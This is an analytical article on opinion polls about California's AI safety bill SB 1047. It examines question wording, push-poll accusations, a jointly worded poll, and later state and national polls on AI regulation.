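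A pollster may still test a weak prediction, as long as respondents also hear the other side. Bold Decision did not mention safety tests, cyberattacks, biological weapons or any other reason somebody might want the bill. It told respondents that the state wanted to fine startups without explaining what the fines were for. The word "safe" first appears in the next question, on whether the federal or state government should make AI policy.

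Leaving out one side of a trade-off can reverse a poll's result. In January 2003, the Pew Research Center found that Americans favoured military action to remove Saddam Hussein by 68 to 25 percent. When Pew added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", they opposed it by 48 to 43. The Chamber's question mentioned the bill's possible drawbacks but none of its intended benefits.

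### The row over the question

The American Prospect reported that the Chamber released the full questions only after its result had appeared in Politico's newsletter. In Britain this would have been a problem for the pollster because, according to Ipsos, the British Polling Council requires its members to publish all relevant questions in the order they asked them. Rosenblatt's memo presents its five questions as "key highlights", so there may have been others.

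Publishing the questionnaire matters because the memo's summary is misleading without it. Rosenblatt writes that likely voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation, jobs and the economy. Bold Decision asked five questions, none of them about that concern. It told respondents that the bill might lead to job losses, found that a plurality opposed the bill, and then reported that the respondents themselves were concerned.

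Wiener said that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". That criticism is fair for the question's second sentence but too harsh for the first, because the new regulator it described was in Wiener's bill at the time. The unnamed Democratic strategist who preferred AIPI's question called the Chamber's "really badly biased" and was surprised that it had produced only 46 percent opposition. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst" and noted that it had not found a majority against the bill.

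This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because Bold Decision offered a "neutral" option that 26 percent chose, which made a majority hard to reach. Of those who chose a side, 62 percent opposed the bill.

Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill, and highlighted the passages on financial penalties. The bill supports the question's wording on penalties and on the new regulator, but not on startups. The July text mentions startups once, in a list of those who should have access to computing power for AI. Rosenblatt did not comment before the article appeared.

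### Was it a push poll?

Wiener also called the question a push poll, but it was not one in the strict sense. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022), the professional body for American pollsters, defines push polls as political telemarketing disguised as research, meant to change voters' minds rather than measure their opinions. The callers typically ask only one or a few questions, conceal or invent the name of their organisation, and contact many thousands of people. They need to reach that many because misleading a thousand voters would not swing an election.

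Wiener was wrong to call the survey a push poll. Bold Decision put its name to the poll and interviewed 1,005 people, well within the 400 to 1,500 that AAPOR considers typical of a real survey. It also published the results, which a push pollster has no reason to collect. The mistake is common. Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017) objects to the same label for a survey of just 341 likely voters in a Virginia legislative district, which a conservative group had commissioned to test its messages.

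Message testing is a legitimate use of polling. A campaign reads its arguments to a sample of voters to find out which ones work, and the wording is often as slanted as an advertisement because the campaign may want to use it in one. The Chamber's question looks much like message testing, although AAPOR says that such surveys usually mention both sides of an issue. A leading question is a broader fault that can appear in any poll, including one whose author didn't notice the slant.

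Calling the poll a message test does not excuse its wording. AAPOR holds message tests to the same ethical standards as other polls and asks whether they include "any false or misleading statements", which this one did. The Chamber made things worse by publicising the answer as voters' opinion of SB 1047, when it was their reaction to an attack on the bill.

### What the 46 percent is good for

The poll is still informative as a message test, because an experiment by the polling firm HarrisX suggests that hostile descriptions don't always produce hostile results. Chung, Trollip and colleagues (2022), in *Putting Things in Context*, asked 12,053 American adults about four issues that most people know little about. They randomly gave respondents neutral, positive or negative background information, or none. On average, negative information raised support by 6 points and opposition by only 2.

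The closest of the four issues to SB 1047 was regulation of blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. With no background information, 28 percent supported regulation and 21 percent opposed it. With negative information, 37 percent supported it and 22 percent opposed it. Many people who had been unsure apparently found a reason to favour regulation in a description meant to put them off. Plant-based meat was the only issue on which negative information clearly increased opposition, from 25 to 32 percent.

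The 46 percent against SB 1047 probably means that the economic case against the bill persuaded some voters. Californians care about lost jobs and struggling startups, and opponents could have expected a campaign about them to win over a fair number of people if nobody answered it. But the Chamber's description of the bill was probably harsher than HarrisX's negative versions, which were meant to be no stronger than its positive ones. It also came after a question about 11 million jobs.

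The poll cannot separate these explanations or show how much of the opposition depended on the false claim about small startups. Someone who opposed fining small companies for disobeying bureaucrats might not have objected to fining Google for skipping a safety test. Bold Decision could have tested this by giving half its respondents a version that mentioned the $100 million threshold.

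## What did voters say when both sides agreed the wording, and how firm were their views?

Likely Californian voters favoured SB 1047 by 62 percent to 25 in a September 2024 poll that a supporter and a critic of the bill wrote together. The supporter was Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), and the critic was Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. Ball wants AI development to go ahead and doubts the case for regulating it. AIPI interviewed 1,018 people through online panels on 13 and 14 September, after the legislature had passed the bill but before Newsom had decided whether to sign it. It reports a margin of error of 3.5 points, which implies much lighter weighting than in its summer polls.

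### What Colson and Ball asked

Their main question described the bill in drier terms than AIPI had used in July and gave more detail about what it would impose. Respondents read that developers of large AI models would have to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance, that a new state board would regulate the models, and that the Attorney General could sue over violations. AIPI's July description had mentioned only safety tests and liability.

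The case against the bill also changed. In July it was about red tape and companies leaving California. In September it was that the bill could centralise power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), which opponents consider essential for competition, innovation and safety research. This is a more serious argument than accusing people of fear mongering, but it may be less persuasive to the public because it takes more background to see why open-source AI matters than why losing jobs is bad. Later in the same poll, 54 percent said they worried more about bad actors using AI, while 31 percent worried more about concentrated power in Big Tech and closed-source models.

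So the main question was fairer than July's, but not a harder test for the bill in every respect. The order of the arguments may also have helped the bill, because people sometimes favour whatever they read last. AIPI had put the opponents' case last in July, whereas Colson and Ball ended with the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI does not report rotating the order.

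Colson and Ball's respondents read that the bill would "create a new state board to regulate these AI models", and they still favoured it by 37 points. The Chamber's poll described a similar new state agency, so the prospect of a new regulator was probably not what turned people against the bill in that poll. The fines on small startups and the threat to jobs are more likely causes.

Ball's involvement makes the wording more credible, but AIPI collected and weighted the answers and wrote the headline, "2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it". The release says the project followed criticism of earlier polls, but it does not name the critics or quote Ball on those polls or this one. His closest comment on the results is in a passage he wrote after the veto, quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. In it, he warned safety advocates against allying with unions and other critics of technology,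 but conceded that "given public sentiment about AI" this might be the easiest path. He evidently thought the public was wary of AI, but the passage does not show whether he thought it had a considered view of SB 1047.

### The lead shrank as the opposing case grew

The 62–25 result was the bill's best in the poll, and the only one reported by Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill. Colson and Ball then asked which side's arguments respondents agreed with more. This time the opponents also argued that laws should deal with AI's current harms and that long-term risks should be left to the national government. Respondents favored the supporters' arguments by 54 to 28.

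In the third question, Colson and Ball named prominent people and groups on each side and added the objection that vague and burdensome rules would hurt startups. The lead, which had been 37 points on the first question and 26 on the second, fell to 15 (48–33, with 19 percent unsure).

Asking people about arguments doesn't by itself shrink a bill's lead. When AIPI did this in its earlier polls, the bill's lead grew from 39 points to 41 in July and from 40 to 54 in early August. The September poll included a fuller opposing case, which is the most plausible reason for the drop.

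The names may have mattered as well. The supporters' list included Hinton, Bengio, Musk, the Los Angeles Times and the Service Employees International Union in California. The critics' list included Pelosi and London Breed, then the mayor of San Francisco. The bill's lead among Democrats fell from 37 points to 18 between the second question and the third, while its lead among Republicans barely moved, from 11 to 9. Learning that two well-known Democrats opposed the bill could have made Democratic voters hesitate, while support from Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that summer, could have reassured Republicans. But the arguments changed at the same time as the names, so it's impossible to separate the two effects using this poll.

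A real campaign over the bill would have looked more like the third question than the first, with familiar politicians and worries about startups. The bill would have started that campaign with less than 50 percent support, but it would still have been the favourite. Nineteen percent of voters were undecided, and opponents would have needed 17 of those 19 points to tie.

### A university poll, and all the California results together

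Academics outside the campaign found an even larger lead for the bill. Researchers at USC, Cal State Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona asked 1,685 likely voters about SB 1047 between 12 and 25 September, in a survey mostly about the November election. According to USC's *State poll* (2024), 56.9 percent supported the bill and 14.7 percent opposed it. A research centre at Cal State Long Beach sponsored the survey.

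The release describes SB 1047 as a bill that would "require developers of advanced artificial intelligence models to adopt safety measures", but it does not include the poll question. If respondents read only a similar description, they were given no more reason to oppose the bill than respondents in the sponsors' polling, and the pollsters' independence would not correct for that.

The September survey's sampling was probably better than AIPI's. For the January 2024 survey in the same series, the researchers drew names at random from the state's voter file and interviewed people in English and Spanish, according to the Long Beach Center for Urban Politics and Policy. If they did so again in September, the doubts about AIPI's online panels don't apply to their result.

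The table compares seven polls of California voters as a whole, so it leaves out the Latino Community Foundation's survey of Latino voters. The last column covers only respondents who took a side.

| Poll (2024) | Arguments respondents read | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Unsure or neutral (%) | Net support | Support among those taking a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | None against | 77 | – | – | – | – |
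| AI Policy Institute, July | Both sides | 59 | 20 | 22 | +39 | 75 |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | Both sides | 65 | 25 | 10 | +40 | 72 |
| Rosenblatt for the Chamber, August | Only against | 28 | 46 | 26 | −18 | 38 |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | Both sides | 70 | – | – | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Both sides | 62 | 25 | 13 | +37 | 71 |
| USC and partners, September | Not published | 57 | 15 | 28 | +42 | 79 |

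Headline support is a poor way to compare these polls because the pollsters differed in how readily they let people decline to answer, which changes the support figure even when opinions are the same. Support in USC's poll was 57 percent, the lowest apart from the Chamber's, but the bill's lead was largest there because so few people opposed it. Among people who took a side, support was between 71 and 79 percent in the four favourable polls with full results.

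The Chamber's 38 percent is far outside that range. Averaging it with the others would make no sense, because the Chamber's respondents judged a very different description of the bill. The other four results don't independently confirm a single figure either, because AIPI ran three of them, and all three included the supporters' warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### California or Washington?

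The Chamber's poll also found that voters preferred federal policy to state policy by two to one, a result the poll's critics mostly ignored. AIPI's polls seem to contradict this, but the polls offered different choices.

| Poll (2024) | The choice | California acts (%) | The alternative (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | California should lead on regulating AI, or avoid harsh regulations | 57 | 16 | 27 |
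| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | California should lead if Congress remains inactive, or only the federal government should regulate | 47 | 34 | 19 |
| Rosenblatt for the Chamber, August | AI policies are best addressed at a state level, or at a federal level | 25 | 51 | 24 |

AIPI's July question contrasts leadership with "overly harsh regulations" and doesn't mention the federal government, so it doesn't show which government people preferred. The Chamber's question is short and neutral, but respondents had just read about state bureaucrats fining startups, which probably lowered their opinion of the state government.

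The Chamber's result and the joint poll's are compatible, because someone can think AI policy belongs with the federal government and still want California to act if Congress doesn't. By September 2024 Congress had not passed anything comparable to SB 1047, so the joint question better matched the decision Newsom faced. Its result was also closer than the vote on the bill itself. Support for state action was 47 percent, short of a majority, and at least a third of respondents agreed with the objection that state laws would create a confusing patchwork.

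Rosenblatt overreached when he summarised the Chamber's result as "Californians want AI policies to be set by the federal government – not California". Respondents said where policy was best made, not that the state should stay out, and they could not answer "both". In May 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Echelon Insights included "both" as an answer in a national poll for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 73 percent wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and that 59 percent opposed the ban.

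Polls since then have followed the same pattern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans in 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, and 52 percent chose the federal government. In a Massachusetts poll that summer, a majority wanted their state to lead on AI safety standards rather than wait for other states or Washington. When Fox News gave voters a longer list of options in December 2025, 28 percent wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. People don't seem to have strong views about which level of government should oversee AI, but they dislike the idea of nobody overseeing it.

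### How firm was the support?

AIPI's July poll contains the best evidence on this, and it is less flattering to the bill than the headline. After saying whether they supported SB 1047, respondents answered some more practical questions:

- Should their state representatives vote for the bill? 47 percent said yes, 15 percent said no and 38 percent weren't sure.
- Should Newsom sign it? 52 percent said yes, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent weren't sure.
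- Would a representative's support for it affect their own vote? 38 percent said it would make them more likely to vote for that person and 16 percent more likely to vote against. For 47 percent it would make no difference.

Support for the bill had been 59 percent a few minutes earlier, with 22 percent unsure. So at least 12 percent of the sample, or a fifth of the bill's supporters, liked the bill but would not say that their representatives should vote for it. Some may have thought it was the legislators' job to decide. But I-don't-know answers rose as soon as the questions left out the description and arguments and called SB 1047 just "the AI regulation bill". People answer this way when they are reacting to a description and don't yet have an opinion of their own.

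The AI Policy Institute next asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure". Sixty percent chose "just right" and 25 percent "not aggressive enough". More than a third of the same people had just said they didn't know whether the bill should pass. Leaving out "not sure" can hide that uncertainty, because "just right" is an easy answer for someone with no opinion. The combined 85 percent is therefore weak evidence that Californians rejected the complaint that the bill went too far.

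Voters were also uncertain about issues other than AI. In the USC survey, 28 percent took no side on SB 1047, and 23 percent took no side on Proposition 36, a measure on the November ballot to increase penalties for theft and drug crimes. A majority of voters could pass Proposition 36 directly, whereas SB 1047's supporters had to convince the governor that voters would remember his decision.

He had little reason to think so. Answers to the re-election question favoured the bill by 38 percent to 16, but people often just repeat their approval of a bill when answering such questions. Few voters choose a representative because of one technical bill, and Newsom could not run for another term as governor anyway. The AI Policy Institute itself acknowledges, in the mission statement at the end of its releases, that AI is "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics".

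The opponents were fewer but cared much more. The law would have directly affected companies and investors, and they could lobby, donate and keep track of who had helped them. In The American Prospect, Lovely totaled the donations from the largest career contributors to the three Silicon Valley members of Congress whose names headed the letter asking for a veto. AI companies, AI investors and software firms in groups opposed to the bill, together with their employees, gave $4.2 million, nearly half of that total. The donations show how much attention one side could give to a bill that most voters would have struggled to describe, but they don't show that money decided anyone's position.

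### Polls since the veto

National polls from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the caution behind the SB 1047 results was real rather than a product of AIPI's wording or panels. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent of adults chose "too quickly" in February 2026 and only 2 percent chose "too slowly". In the Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters preferred developing AI carefully over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

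The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bears more directly on regulation. Its surveys each covered about 1,300 US adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. Fifty-three percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 83 percent of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative and 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. Support for more regulation therefore extends beyond Democrats and people who fear the technology.

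A 2025 survey by Carnegie California, the Carnegie Endowment's office in the state, offers independent evidence consistent with these results, though less specific. It found anxiety and uncertainty about AI's effects and majority support for protecting whistleblowers. By then Newsom had signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

The closest later parallel to the SB 1047 polls is MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic paid for. It covered 1,264 registered Massachusetts voters between 23 June and 1 July, while the state Senate was preparing to debate safety rules for major AI developers. Anthropic had an interest in showing support, since it favours more government oversight than many of its competitors do, but the method was sound. According to MassINC's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful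 AI models*, the pollster drew the sample from the voter file, reached people by phone, text and online, and accounted for weighting in its 3.7-point margin of error.

GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that three-quarters of those Massachusetts voters supported the proposed rules. Average support for nine specific measures, such as reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and fines of up to $1 million per violation, was only 56 percent. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, by contrast, the eight elements of SB 1047 averaged 65 percent support, while the bill itself, the only item presented with opposing arguments, got 59 percent. The Massachusetts gap is harder to interpret without knowing how the pollster presented the nine measures, but it is consistent with voters liking the idea of AI safety rules more than any particular list of them.

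Advocacy groups have also kept using polls to press individual politicians. On 22 May, the Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that most voters in California's 23rd congressional district opposed efforts by their Republican representative, Jay Obernolte, to "weaken AI catastrophic risk protection". On 1 June, the group announced a similar result for Lori Trahan, a Democrat who represents the 3rd district of Massachusetts. Public Policy Polling conducted both surveys. Obernolte and Trahan would presumably not describe their proposals as weakening protection against catastrophe. If the questions used the same language as the press releases, the majorities against the proposals are about as informative as the Chamber's 46 percent.
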